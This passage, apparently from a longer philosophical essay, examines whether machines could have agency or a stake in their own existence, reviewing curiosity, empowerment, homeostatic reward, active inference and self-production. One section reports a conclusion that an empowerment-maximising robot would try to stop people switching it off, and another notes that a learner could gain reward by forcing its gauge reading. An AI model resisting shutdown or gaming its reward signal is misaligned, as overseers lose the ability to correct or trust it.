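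Tomczyk (2024) argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the 2009 conditions apply to some systems that are not organisms. One example is a person using a device, such as a computer or an aid that replaces one sense with another. The person and the device continually affect each other, so Tomczyk treats them as a single system that pursues something of value to it.

Tomczyk draws on the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins, who reconsiders the kitten warmed by its mother. If we treat the kitten and its mother as one system, the movement comes from inside that system, which then meets all three conditions. Tomczyk concludes that observers can pick out different agents depending on what they want to study.

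But the individuality condition requires the system itself to draw its boundary. If an observer may redraw it to suit her research, the condition no longer excludes anything, and the workplace table, lamp and pen in Barandiaran and colleagues' example could also be part of an agent. The person and her computer also fail the requirement that each process would run down without the others, because she can switch the computer off and carry on living, and it will be intact when she returns.

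Groups are better candidates, and Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, counts governments as real agents. Stapleton and Froese note that institutions can outlast the people who pass through them. However, Tomczyk reports the systems theorist John Mingers's objection that a self-producing system makes its own components, but a group does not make its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once.

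The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoids this problem by treating communications, not people, as the components of a social system. A question leads to an answer, which leads to another question, and the system lasts only while this continues. Communications do run down in the way the 2009 definition requires. Mingers objects that Luhmann never adequately explains how one communication produces another without the people who speak and listen.

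Tomczyk's example of a group norm is waiting one's turn in a queue. She holds that the queue itself produces this norm, but people usually know how to queue before they join one, so the norm seems to come from the wider society. She admits that it is hard to attribute a goal to a queue. A club that changes its rules when its membership falls would be a stronger example, because it responds to a threat to its existence.

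Tomczyk accepts that the living members of these systems are directly responsible for meeting the asymmetry and normativity conditions. She still concludes that an agent need not be alive, since agency could arise from other processes, such as communication in language. Her examples suggest only that a system can be an agent without being alive as a whole. Each has a living part, so they give little evidence that an agent could exist without any living parts.

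## Motivation as a quantity that a machine computes

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when it comes from the activity itself, as when a kitten plays or an amateur pianist practises, and extrinsic when it comes from a separate result, such as money or praise. In 1971 Edward Deci reported that students he had paid to solve puzzles later spent less of their free time on them than students he had not paid. He and Richard Ryan, who did much to establish the concept, trace intrinsic motivation to psychological needs, including the need to feel competent and the need to experience one's actions as freely chosen.

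Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea of intrinsic motivation but left out the needs. They wanted programs that would explore and acquire skills without being given a task, so they wrote reward formulas that depend only on the learner's own states or predictions. In 2007 the roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan sorted these intrinsic rewards by what they measure. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how well the learner predicts what it senses, and competence-based rewards depend on how well it reaches goals it sets itself. Morphological rewards depend on patterns in the sensor readings, such as their stability, regardless of what the learner has learned.

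Oudeyer and Kaplan also pointed out that a machine can compute a reward internally without the reward being intrinsic. An intrinsic reward, in their sense, does not depend on which quantities the sensors measure. A robot could apply the same curiosity formula to a camera or a microphone, but a formula that rewards a full battery must refer to the battery gauge. Many researchers use the term more loosely and include the battery reward.

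### Curiosity

The simplest curiosity reward is the learner's prediction error:

reward = (what happened − what the learner predicted)²

Suppose a robot can look at a lamp that is always on or at a coin that lands heads or tails at random. We score "on" and "heads" as 1, and "off" and "tails" as 0. The robot starts by predicting 0.5 for both. Its prediction for the lamp rises by 0.1 with each look, but 0.5 remains its best prediction for the coin.

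| Look | Error for the lamp | Error for the coin | Drop in error for the lamp | Drop in error for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the robot's reward is its prediction error, the lamp soon gives no reward, while the coin gives a reward of 0.25 forever. The robot ends up watching the coin, even though it has nothing left to learn from doing so. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem because a television showing static has the same effect.

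Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) review several remedies in *Empowerment*. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "artificial curiosity" bases the reward on how boring the surroundings are, and counts both fully predictable and purely random surroundings as boring. Kaplan and Oudeyer reward learning progress, which is roughly the drop in error in the last two columns of the table. The coin then gives no reward, and the lamp gives a reward only while the robot is still learning about it. However, a subject that is hard to start learning also gives no reward.

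### Empowerment

Salge and colleagues begin their review by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to have options. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures the options that an agent has. It is the most information that the agent's actions can carry into what it later senses:

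empowerment = max I(S;A)

A is the action, S is the later sensory state, and I is mutual information, which Krakauer and colleagues use to look for individuals. The maximum is taken over all possible ways of choosing among the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

If each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to log2 of the number of different states the agent can reach. For example, suppose an agent on a grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. In the open it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log2 5 = 2.32 bits. Next to a wall it can reach four squares (2 bits), and in a corner only three (1.58 bits). When empowerment is calculated over more steps, it depends on more of the surroundings. In a maze of 10 by 10 squares, empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent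 can reach 11 squares from the worst position and 46 from the best.

The agent must also be able to sense the effects of its actions. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of a grid. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, the box did not affect empowerment. When the agent could also sense the box, empowerment was higher near it, because two routes to the same square might leave the box in different places. A box that the agent could not push blocked its way, so empowerment near the box was lower whether or not the agent could sense it.

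An agent of this kind is not drawn to random noise, because if a coin lands at random whatever the agent does, its actions carry no information about the result. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) proposes empowerment as a motive for avoiding unpredictable agents. There is also some evidence that people care about something similar. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration, and performed better when their empowerment was high.

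Empowerment also fails when the agent looks too few or too many steps ahead. An agent that looks only one step ahead cannot tell the middle of a small room from an open field. If it looks 100 steps ahead in the 10-by-10 maze, it can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log2 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere and it has no reason to prefer any square. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Looking further ahead also takes much more computation, because the number of action sequences grows from 3,125 for five steps to nearly 10 million for ten.

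A more basic problem is that an agent that only keeps its options open has no reason to use any of them. The article *Active Inference* (2026), which considers empowerment as a way to compare the agency of AI systems, gives the example of a simulated agent that looks for cheese. The agent has three actions and starts with an empowerment of 1 bit. If it first visits a cue, its empowerment rises to log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If it goes right and finds cheese, all its further actions lead to the same observation and its empowerment falls to 0, so by this measure the agent is worst off when it has found what it was looking for. The pianist and the hunger striker also give up options for something they care about more.

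*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) pairs empowerment with plasticity, a converse quantity that measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The article proves that the two quantities can be in tension, so a designer may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. It also speculatively defines an agent as an input-output system that has some of both. This definition is simple and measurable, but a thermostat seems to meet it, because the temperature affects when it switches the heating and the switching affects the temperature it later senses.

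### Homeostatic reward

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar within limits. A homeostatic reward pays for moving such a quantity closer to a set point:

reward = |set point − level before| − |set point − level after|

Suppose the set point for stored energy is 10 and a meal adds 5. For a learner at level 4, the meal reduces the distance to the set point from 6 to 1 and earns a reward of 5. For a learner at level 9, the same meal increases the distance from 1 to 4 and earns a reward of −3. Food is therefore rewarding only when the learner is short of energy. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed a more general version that combines several quantities.

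A learner gains nothing overall by starving itself and then recovering, because the reward it gains as the level rises only makes up for what it lost as the level fell. But the reward depends only on the measured level, so a learner that forced the gauge to read 10 would get as much reward as one that ate. And once the level is at the set point, the learner has no reason to do anything except keep it there, whereas Salge and colleagues note that a well-fed animal in no pain may still have an urge to explore.

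### Free energy and expected states

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, does without a separate reward. It treats perception and action as two ways of reducing a single quantity called free energy:

free energy = surprise + estimation error

Surprise is −log2 p, where p is the probability of a sensory state for a system of that kind, and it does not refer to the feeling of surprise. If a fish is in water with probability 0.99 and on land with probability 0.01, its surprise is about 0.01 bits in water and 6.6 bits on land. Free energy is surprise plus the estimation error, the gap between the system's estimate of what is happening outside it and the best estimate its senses allow. This error is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Kiverstein and colleagues explain that theorists use free energy because a system cannot calculate surprise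 directly, since it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. The system can calculate free energy, and keeping free energy low keeps surprise low too.

According to the free energy principle, every system that maintains its organization in a changing environment behaves as if it were minimizing free energy. A system can reduce free energy by improving its estimate or by acting so that it ends up in a more probable state, as a stranded fish does when it flops back into the water.

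When modellers describe an animal as acting to reduce surprise, they write its preferences as expected states. Otherwise, the model might imply that the animal would do best to sit in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens. If the model assigns a high probability to being fed, hunger is surprising, and the animal can reduce the surprise by leaving the room to find food. But people often expect what they don't want, as a patient may expect pain. Many models therefore use one set of probabilities for what the agent predicts and another for what it prefers, and the modeller usually supplies the second.

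When the agent has to plan, it chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy, which amounts to maximizing the sum of instrumental and epistemic value. Instrumental value is higher when the agent expects to observe what it prefers, and epistemic value is higher when it expects to learn more about its surroundings. Kiverstein and colleagues describe a chemotaxis simulation by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues that works this way. The simulated bacterium tumbles while it can still learn something by tumbling, and runs once it expects running to take it up the gradient. It achieved at least some chemotaxis. This method combines curiosity with the pursuit of a goal without needing an extra term for exploration. But the goal is an input to the simulation, just as a set point is an input to a homeostatic reward.

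### Markov blankets and real boundaries

Active inference also formally defines a system's boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of the system from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing the state of the outside does not help us predict the inside. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a cell, the obvious candidates are the receptors and pumps in its membrane.

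Markov blankets are easy to find, however. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam influence each other through it and can come to swing in step. We can describe each as inferring the other's motion and minimizing free energy. Kiverstein and colleagues accept such descriptions, which they mention other researchers have extended even to pebbles, but they call this "mere active inference" and reserve "adaptive active inference" for systems that select actions by their expected free energy.

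Several enactivists object that the formalism cannot identify which systems have boundaries and norms of their own. The philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that an organism replaces its material almost constantly, so we must know how it is organized before we can locate its Markov blanket. Vicente Raja and colleagues add that, unlike a cell's membrane, a Markov blanket is not made by anything inside the system. López-Díaz and Gershenson, who cite Nave's 2025 work, repeat the objection and point out that candles and power grids may also fit such a description. They treat active inference as a useful modelling tool that presupposes an account of agency.

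To answer Nave's and Raja's objections, Kiverstein and colleagues propose giving each process in a cell its own Markov blanket. One process enables another when its active states keep the other's sensory states within the range the other needs. If every process in a network enables some other process in it, the network is operationally closed and produces itself as a unit.

The proposal shows that modellers could express operational closure in the language of active inference, but the objection remains. The two pendulums also keep each other's states within a narrow range. The cell differs because its processes break down outside their range, while a pendulum that falls out of step only swings differently. A modeller has to learn this from chemistry, because the blankets are alike. Kiverstein and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the free energy principle needs enactive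 cognitive science to explain meaning. They also say that the formal models they have in mind have yet to be built.

Miguel Aguilera and colleagues raise a more technical problem. In a class of simple linear systems, they find that the mathematics works only if the influences between agent and environment are fully symmetrical. The principle would then not cover agents in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, which require interactional asymmetry. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that the principle also leaves out history. A system that always returns to the same set of states soon loses all trace of its past, whereas living things can change irreversibly, as when a tadpole becomes a frog.

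Kiverstein and colleagues give much the same answer to both, which is that a real system can violate the assumptions for a while and still conform to them on average. They expect an agent that balances exploration against its goals to keep moving between patterns of activity without settling into one, which would allow for history. They also consider it a fallacy to assume that a real system must have every property of its model. That is reasonable, since physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes. But if the Markov blanket is a deliberate simplification, it cannot also be what makes the boundary between a cell and its surroundings a fact about the cell.

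### Rewards that someone else fixed

Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems that only satisfy outside norms cannot serve as models of agency, and they give the example of optimization "according to an externally fixed function". This appears to exclude every method described so far, because a programmer writes the curiosity formula, decides how many steps ahead to measure empowerment, picks the set point, or specifies the preferred states.

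One could reply that only the reward formula comes from outside the learner. What a curious learner finds rewarding depends on what it has already learned, so two learners with the same formula and different histories will seek out different things. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) allow for this in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* by asking separately whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses comes from the system itself.

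| Kind of system | What it can evaluate | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Nothing, without labels from people | The labels |
| Symbolic planning | Whether it has met a stated condition | A goal stated in advance |
| Feedback control | How close it is to its target now | A target or cost set in advance |
| Reinforcement learning | How good its behaviour was, given what followed | A reward function set in advance |
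| Intrinsic rewards and active inference | Its own progress, predictions or expected surprise | Partly the learner's own activity |

They conclude that the methods in the last row come closer to the enactive idea, but that full autonomy, in which norms arise from the system's own organization, "remains unrealized". One of them, Richard Sutton, is a founder of reinforcement learning, so the conclusion doesn't come from hostility to the field.

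The curiosity reward determines what the learner does, but the learner's existence does not depend on whether the reward is the right one. If a programmer reverses the sign of this reward, the learner will seek out whatever it already predicts well. It will learn less but run just as smoothly. Reversing the link between metabolism and tumbling in Egbert and colleagues' simulated cells, by contrast, would have killed them. Barandiaran and colleagues require this kind of dependence when they write that an agent must benefit or suffer from its actions in a way that matters for its continued activity.

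Their rule excludes systems that *only* satisfy outside norms, so it does not exclude every machine with a reward function. A machine might maximize a reward that someone else wrote and, by doing so, keep itself in existence.

### Could empowerment serve an enactive agent?

Guckelsberger and Salge (2016), in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that empowerment is suited to this role. They start from two requirements that Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke set for enactive AI in 2009. An artificial agent should generate its own identity, and it should regulate its interactions in relation to the limits of its viability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

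1. An agent with zero empowerment has no influence on anything it can sense, so it cannot obtain the energy and materials it needs or recover without help. Zero empowerment therefore marks the limit of its viability.
2. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to keep it above zero. This resembles autopoiesis, in which a system maintains its own organization.
3. Empowerment falls before it reaches zero, so it can warn of danger. An agent on a narrow bridge in a high wind has fewer reliable options near the edge, even if nothing has harmed it yet.
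4. An agent that acts to increase its empowerment therefore distinguishes dangerous tendencies from safe ones and moves away from the dangerous ones, as Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires.

Empowerment has an advantage over a homeostatic reward for a single variable because it can reflect losses that do not affect that variable. If someone switched off a robot with a full battery, its empowerment would drop to zero, but a reward based on battery charge would not change. Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that a robot that acted to maintain its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

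The third and fourth steps are persuasive, at least for dangers the agent can foresee. In a simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximized empowerment also stayed alive when resources were scarce.

The first step is weaker. A patient under general anaesthetic has zero empowerment, because she cannot influence anything she can perceive, yet her cells go on producing themselves. A switched-off robot also has zero empowerment, but it will work again when switched back on. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that switching off a conventional robot is usually unproblematic. They reply that decay will eventually destroy it, but that is true of any switched-off appliance.

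The second step shows only that empowerment helps to preserve itself. A chess program that keeps its options open also preserves its ability to do so, but it produces none of its own parts. Operational closure is a relation between processes that depend on one another, so a single quantity can't replace it.

Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximizing empowerment does not by itself make an agent's existence precarious, and they assume that something has already established the agent's boundary. They therefore conclude only that if an agent's existence is already precarious, the importance that empowerment assigns to things would express genuine concern. That is plausible, but things would matter to such an agent because its existence was precarious, and empowerment would be its way of finding out which things mattered. Another good method of detecting danger might work as well.

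### Did evolution fix our drives too?

Someone who builds curious machines could object that if a fixed function from outside disqualifies a machine, an inherited drive should disqualify an animal too. A kitten didn't choose to enjoy playing. As Salge and colleagues point out, an animal that burns itself doesn't work out the effect on its chances of survival. It feels pain, which evolution supplied as a proxy for survival, and moves away. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* similarly distinguishes the immediate cause of a behaviour, such as an urge to learn, from its ultimate cause, which is evolution.

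Evolution, unlike a programmer, has no intentions, but this difference does not answer the objection. If it did, a motive could be one's own only if nobody had designed it. Two identical machines could then differ in whether their motives were their own, because an engineer wrote the reward for one and a random search found the reward for the other. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who rejects machine motives simply because a person chose them. Where a goal came from does not determine whose goal it is, as the case of the woman whose parents gave her a love of music suggested.

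It fails against Barandiaran and colleagues' account, which concerns how a drive relates to the rest of the system now. An animal's body builds and repairs the nerves that produce pain, and pain helps protect that body. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing. By contrast, a curious learner's program does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on, which would run equally well with a different program.

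Some animal behaviour also fails this standard, which is a problem for enactivists if they apply it consistently. A reflex or drive that never changes with the animal's condition is much like the fixed subsystems that Barandiaran and colleagues treat as outside constraints on an agent. Hunger meets the standard better, because it usually subsides when the animal has eaten. But a homeostatic reward also changes with the learner's internal state, so sensitivity to that state cannot distinguish it from hunger. The difference is that the hungry animal has a body that will fall apart if it does not eat, and the learner does not.

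## Whether a machine could have something at stake

A program rewarded for keeping its energy reading near a set point loses only reward when it fails. Researchers have proposed several things a machine would need in order to have more at stake. The least demanding proposal requires internal variables that the machine must keep within bounds. Others require a body that can break, or one that produces itself, and some theorists argue that no computation could ever be enough.

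### Keeping a variable within bounds

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat in the late 1940s to show how a machine could adapt without anyone specifying the right response. It had four units, each with a magnet that swung on a pivot. The position of each magnet determined the current its unit sent to the others, which moved their magnets. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a stepping switch in its unit changed the effect of the incoming currents, using settings that Ashby had chosen at random. The switch kept stepping until the magnet stayed near the centre.

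Each switch had 25 positions, so the four together had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby could reverse a connection, or tie two magnets together so that they had to move as one, and the homeostat would step through settings until it was stable again. He thought animals learn in a similar way, changing their behavior when an "essential variable", such as blood sugar, leaves the range in which they can live.

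In 2000 Di Paolo applied this idea to simulated robots that steered towards lights. Each robot had two light sensors, two wheels and a small artificial neural network. A neuron's incoming connections changed only when its activity left a certain range. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to select robots that both approached lights and kept their neurons within range. He then swapped the left and right sensors, so that a robot that had turned towards a light now turned away from it. This pushed neurons out of range and their connections began to change. After a long period robots approached lights again, although their simulated evolution had not included swapped sensors.

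*Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010), which builds on this model, calls it a minimal replication of a human adaptation experiment that Taylor reported in 1962. People wearing glasses that swap left and right also blunder about at first and gradually learn to cope.

The robot recovered because selection had linked approaching lights with keeping its neurons in range, so its connections went on changing until its behavior kept the neurons in range. No part of the robot measured whether it was getting closer to a light. If selection had linked the range with avoiding lights, the same mechanism would presumably have restored avoidance.

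The range was therefore a norm that came from Di Paolo, much as the set point in a homeostatic reward comes from the programmer. A neuron that left the range did not die, and a magnet at the end of its swing was not damaged. Both machines detect and correct departures from a limit, as Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires. But an animal dies if what Ashby called its essential variables stay beyond their limits, whereas either machine would continue to exist.

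### Design principles and vulnerable bodies

Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009) that giving a program a body and sensors does not make anything matter to it. They required an agent to generate its own identity and to regulate its interactions in relation to its viability, and they meant these two requirements to work together. Di Paolo's robots come close to meeting the second, but an engineer chose the limit. A system that generated its own identity would also generate the conditions for its continued existence, so an engineer would not need to choose a limit.

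If the goals must come from the system, an engineer cannot specify them and can only set up conditions in which a self-maintaining system might form. This makes the principles awkward for anyone who wants a useful machine, because a system with its own goals might not do the work its builder had in mind.

The principles also leave open what the machine should maintain. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would concern its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. The battery is a weak candidate, since recharging it undoes the harm of running flat. Learned competence is more promising, because neural networks often lose old skills when trained on new tasks. A robot that practised old skills to keep them would be protecting something it could really lose, like Barandiaran's networks of habits.

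Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio focus on hardware in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). Engineers usually respond to breakages by making a robot tougher. Man and Damasio instead recommend soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout, so that the robot can detect damage and act to limit it. They think a robot that was at risk and regulated its own condition might develop something like feelings.

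In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) also trace motivation to fragility and mortality. They write that a system has no reason to act if it cannot perish, or at least suffer strain or damage.

A vulnerable robot has more at stake than a curious program. Reversing the program's reward would not harm it, but if a programmer reversed a soft robot's response to damage, so that it sought out sharp edges, the robot would soon tear itself apart. Like a bacterium, the robot must regulate its behaviour in the right direction to continue existing.

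But vulnerability is easy to add. Suppose an engineer attaches a small bomb to a thermostat and sets it to explode if the room gets too cold. The thermostat now has to regulate the temperature to go on existing, yet the cold seems to matter no more to it than before. Its success only prevents the explosion, whereas a bacterium that finds food uses it to rebuild itself. The soft robot is somewhere between the two, because its behaviour protects its body but does not produce any of it.

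### Whether only self-producing matter will do

Alvaro Moreno and Arantza Etxeberria argued in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005) that this difference extends to the materials they are made of. In a cell, the chemistry that builds the body also powers and shapes what the cell does. A robot's builders assemble it from finished parts and give it a controller. Those parts persist whether or not the robot acts well, whereas a cell must keep replacing its parts as they break down. On this view, better software cannot give a robot a stake in what it does, because the problem is what the robot is made of.

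The argument is convincing about ordinary robots, but it may not exclude one that repaired and rebuilt itself. Such a robot would soon stop working if it stopped maintaining itself, even if its parts were fairly durable. Suppose it has 50 essential parts, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any week. Without repairs, the chance that all 50 still work is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, after one week and below 1% after ten.

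Replacing worn parts from a warehouse would not count as self-production, because someone else would be making the parts. A robot that made its own motors, circuits and tools from raw materials would come much closer. We should not require it to make everything, since no animal does. People must get nine amino acids from food, and they also need vitamins, some of which serve as working parts of enzymes.

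Moreno and Etxeberria could reply that the robot's parts would still outlast its activity. If the robot stopped, its gears would stay intact for years, and someone could replace the broken part and start it again. But we cannot revive a dead cell by adding a fresh enzyme. Jaeger and colleagues describe how a cell's processes build one another, so none can begin unless the others are already running. The biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr calls this the "starting problem".

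This difference is real, but there are intermediate cases. Tooth enamel lasts long after its owner dies, and a bacterial spore can survive for years with almost no activity and then resume growth. If a spore belongs to a living thing with something at stake, being able to stop and restart cannot by itself disqualify a robot. A robot would seem to meet the 2009 definition if it made its essential parts, would lose them if it stopped, and adjusted its behaviour to prevent this.

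Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, would probably still exclude it. The two cell biologists hold that life has a "radical materiality", meaning that what an organism does is inseparable from the particular materials it is made of. A hammer can be wood or steel as long as it drives nails, and the same software can run on different computers. They think DNA, proteins and membranes cannot be replaced in this way, and that agency is inseparable from them too. They conclude that machines are unlikely to develop agency of their own.

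A cell would not work if its proteins were replaced with steel, which shows that cells need their materials but not that every possible agent needs the same ones. All the uncontroversial agents we know of are living things. This is some evidence that agency is connected to life, though it would be stronger if anyone had built a non-living system that produced itself and found that it lacked agency.

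Soto and Sonnenschein also appeal to history, noting that a flame can arise spontaneously but every organism comes from an earlier one. Such descent cannot be a strict requirement for agency, because the first cells presumably had no parent cells. If chemists built a working bacterium from scratch, it would also be odd to deny that it was an agent while calling its daughter cells agents.

Their most useful challenge is to ask who would judge whether an artificial agent had succeeded, the agent or its creator. For most machines, it would be the creator. The self-building robot would also have a second standard, because it could do the job its maker wanted and still fail to keep rebuilding itself. Both standards could apply at once, as they do to a sheepdog, which has its own needs and is also useful to the farmer.

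López-Díaz and Gershenson take a more open position than Soto and Sonnenschein. In their view, closure of constraints does not depend on any particular material, so a synthetic, non-living system could count as an agent. They add that people cannot yet build such machines, or even a fully autonomous cell from scratch, but they treat this as a limit of present engineering.

### Real and simulated cells

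If materials don't matter, perhaps a simulated cell could have something at stake. Egbert and colleagues' simulated cells need food to keep going, so we can describe what is good or bad for them in the same terms we use for a bacterium.

Simulating something produces it in some cases but not in others. A simulated calculation is a calculation, and a game of chess on a computer is still chess, but a simulated rainstorm does not get anyone wet, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980. The usual objection to a machine having norms is that simulating them would not produce them either. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether norms are more like calculation or rain in this respect.

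On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, simulating an autonomous system does not give a machine anything at stake, because the processes in such a system must actually run down without one another. In a simulated cell, the concentration of the catalyst falls because the program subtracts from a stored number, and the computer does the same work to store a low concentration as a high one. When the simulated cell dies, the processor that carried out its reactions is unaffected, so the cell's processes were never keeping the processor going. We can learn a great deal about systems with norms from the simulation, but nothing in the computer has those norms.

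A computer worm is a harder case because it is not a simulation. It occupies real memory, and its survival may depend on copying itself faster than security software can delete it. However, it does not make the computers or operating systems that run it, and a stored copy can remain unchanged for years without doing anything. It resembles a biological virus, which Soto and Sonnenschein exclude because it cannot act without a host's machinery. López-Díaz and Gershenson also deny that an isolated virus is autonomous, though they allow that within a host it can take part in agent-like processes.

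### The argument that agency cannot be computed

Jaeger and colleagues go further than the argument from materials. They hold that living agency is not a computation, because every organism has to pick out what matters in its situation and no algorithm can fully do this. They call this capacity relevance realization. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where nobody could list in advance everything that might matter. A person locked out of her house might use a window, a neighbour's ladder or a hairpin, and the things that could help have no property in common that marks them as relevant.
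2. An algorithm works in a "small world" of symbols and rules that someone has already defined.
3. Rules can solve a problem only once something has determined which features of the situation belong to the problem.
4. If another algorithm determined this, it would need its own range of options to search. Something would have to define that range, and so on without end.
5. Relevance realization is therefore not an algorithmic process, although algorithms can imitate parts of it.
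6. Agency depends on relevance realization, so agency is not computation.

The regress in step 4 stops if the system starts with some way of responding. The bacterium that Jaeger and colleagues use as an example seems to start with one. They describe its swimming towards nutrients as an evolved automatism with very little flexibility, yet they count it as basic relevance realization. If an inherited response can end the regress for a bacterium, a built-in one could do the same for a robot.

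They could answer that the bacterium's response, unlike the robot's, serves its own goals. They say that nothing can be relevant to a system that wants nothing. But that answer distinguishes the bacterium from the robot by self-production, so the claim about algorithms adds little.

Step 2 is also less secure for a program with sensors than for one that manipulates a fixed set of symbols, because a learning program can come to respond to a feature that no programmer thought of. Jaeger and colleagues reply that the programmer has still implicitly supplied the frame within which it learns. That is fair, but a bacterium's receptors also limit what it can respond to. Evolution can give its descendants new receptors, and much of the argument concerns how evolution can create possibilities that nobody could have listed. This may show that we cannot predict where a lineage will go, but it does not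 show that a single bacterium does something an algorithm could not.

Jaeger and colleagues support their case by comparing it with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some truths about numbers unprovable. The comparison is suggestive, but Gödel's theorem does not imply that any physical process is beyond computation. A computer can generate every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, even though some truths will not be among them.

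They also predict that purely algorithmic systems will never think and act like human beings, which is a separate claim from the one about agency. A program could match people at every task and still have nothing at stake, so progress in AI could refute the prediction without showing that the program acts on its own behalf.

### Rosen's closed loop

Part of Jaeger and colleagues' case relies on Rosen's earlier claim that no algorithm can completely capture an organism. Rosen based this claim on the loop in his metabolism-repair systems. Its equations for metabolism, f = Φ(b), and repair, Φ = β(f), combine into one:

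f = β(f)(b)

The metabolism f now appears on both sides, so we seem to need f before we can work out what f is. Rosen thought this kind of circularity put organisms beyond the reach of algorithms.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart reply in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009) that computers handle circular definitions all the time. For instance, we can define the factorial of a number in terms of the factorial of the number one lower: n! = n × (n − 1)!, with 0! = 1. A program that follows this rule calculates 3! as 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

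They work in the lambda calculus, a formal language that the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s and that can express anything a computer can calculate. In this language a function can take any function as its input, including itself. As a result, for every function F there is an expression x such that x = F(x). If we let F(x) = β(x)(b), we can use x as f, so the equation has a solution.

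This guarantee does not ensure that the expression's value can be calculated. If F(x) = x + 1, the expression exists, but calculating its value goes on forever. It therefore matters that Mossio and colleagues give a specific expression for Rosen's closure in *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus*, and conclude that there is no obstacle in principle to simulating it on a computer. They also ask whether closure captures everything important about living things, so they do not claim to have put life into a program.

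In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) say that Rosen's basic insight, that an organism must make its own catalysts, is uncontroversial. They attribute much of the continuing dispute to confusion about the logic he used to explain how an organism could do this.

Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument assumes we can model living systems without regard to time or material, which enactivists cannot accept. Adding time makes the circle much less mysterious. Today's enzymes make the products from which the cell makes tomorrow's enzymes, so no enzyme has to exist before itself. A computer can calculate such a sequence one day at a time. López-Díaz and Gershenson also add time, giving each process its own delay, although they think Korbak did not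 adequately justify doing so. They justify it on the grounds that real constraints wear out and need replacing at different rates.

Jaeger and colleagues can resist all these replies with their claim that it makes no sense to ask whether organisms are computable if nobody can completely formalize them. A model of Rosen's equations would then not show that organisms are computable, because the equations already leave something out. But this returns to the argument about relevance, which has the problems described above.

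The dispute about computability also leaves open whether a machine could have something at stake. If Mossio and colleagues are right that a computer can calculate how a self-producing system behaves, the computer still does not produce itself by doing so. If Rosen is right that it cannot, engineers might still build a physical system that produces itself, because an artefact can do things besides run algorithms.

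### Requirements that experiments could test

López-Díaz and Gershenson try to replace the yes-or-no question with four conditions that investigators could test separately. They pair each condition with a way a system might seem to meet it without doing so.

| Condition | What the system does | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue | Order that the system's own constraints do not maintain, as in a flame |
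| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states that keep it viable | A goal assigned from outside, or simply settling into equilibrium |
| Agency | Uses an internally maintained form of anticipation to change its dealings with its environment | Fixed feedback on variables that someone else chose |
| Open-endedness | Changes which variables, actions and norms are available to it | Adjusting parameters within a fixed set of possibilities |

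A system can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others, and it need not meet them in the table's order. On this scheme, the homeostat meets none of them. It searches for stable settings, but Ashby supplied the variable, the limit and the list of settings. Di Paolo's robots fail for similar reasons, despite their impressive recovery.

For autonomy, López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a six-step test. Applied to the robot that rebuilds itself, it would go like this:

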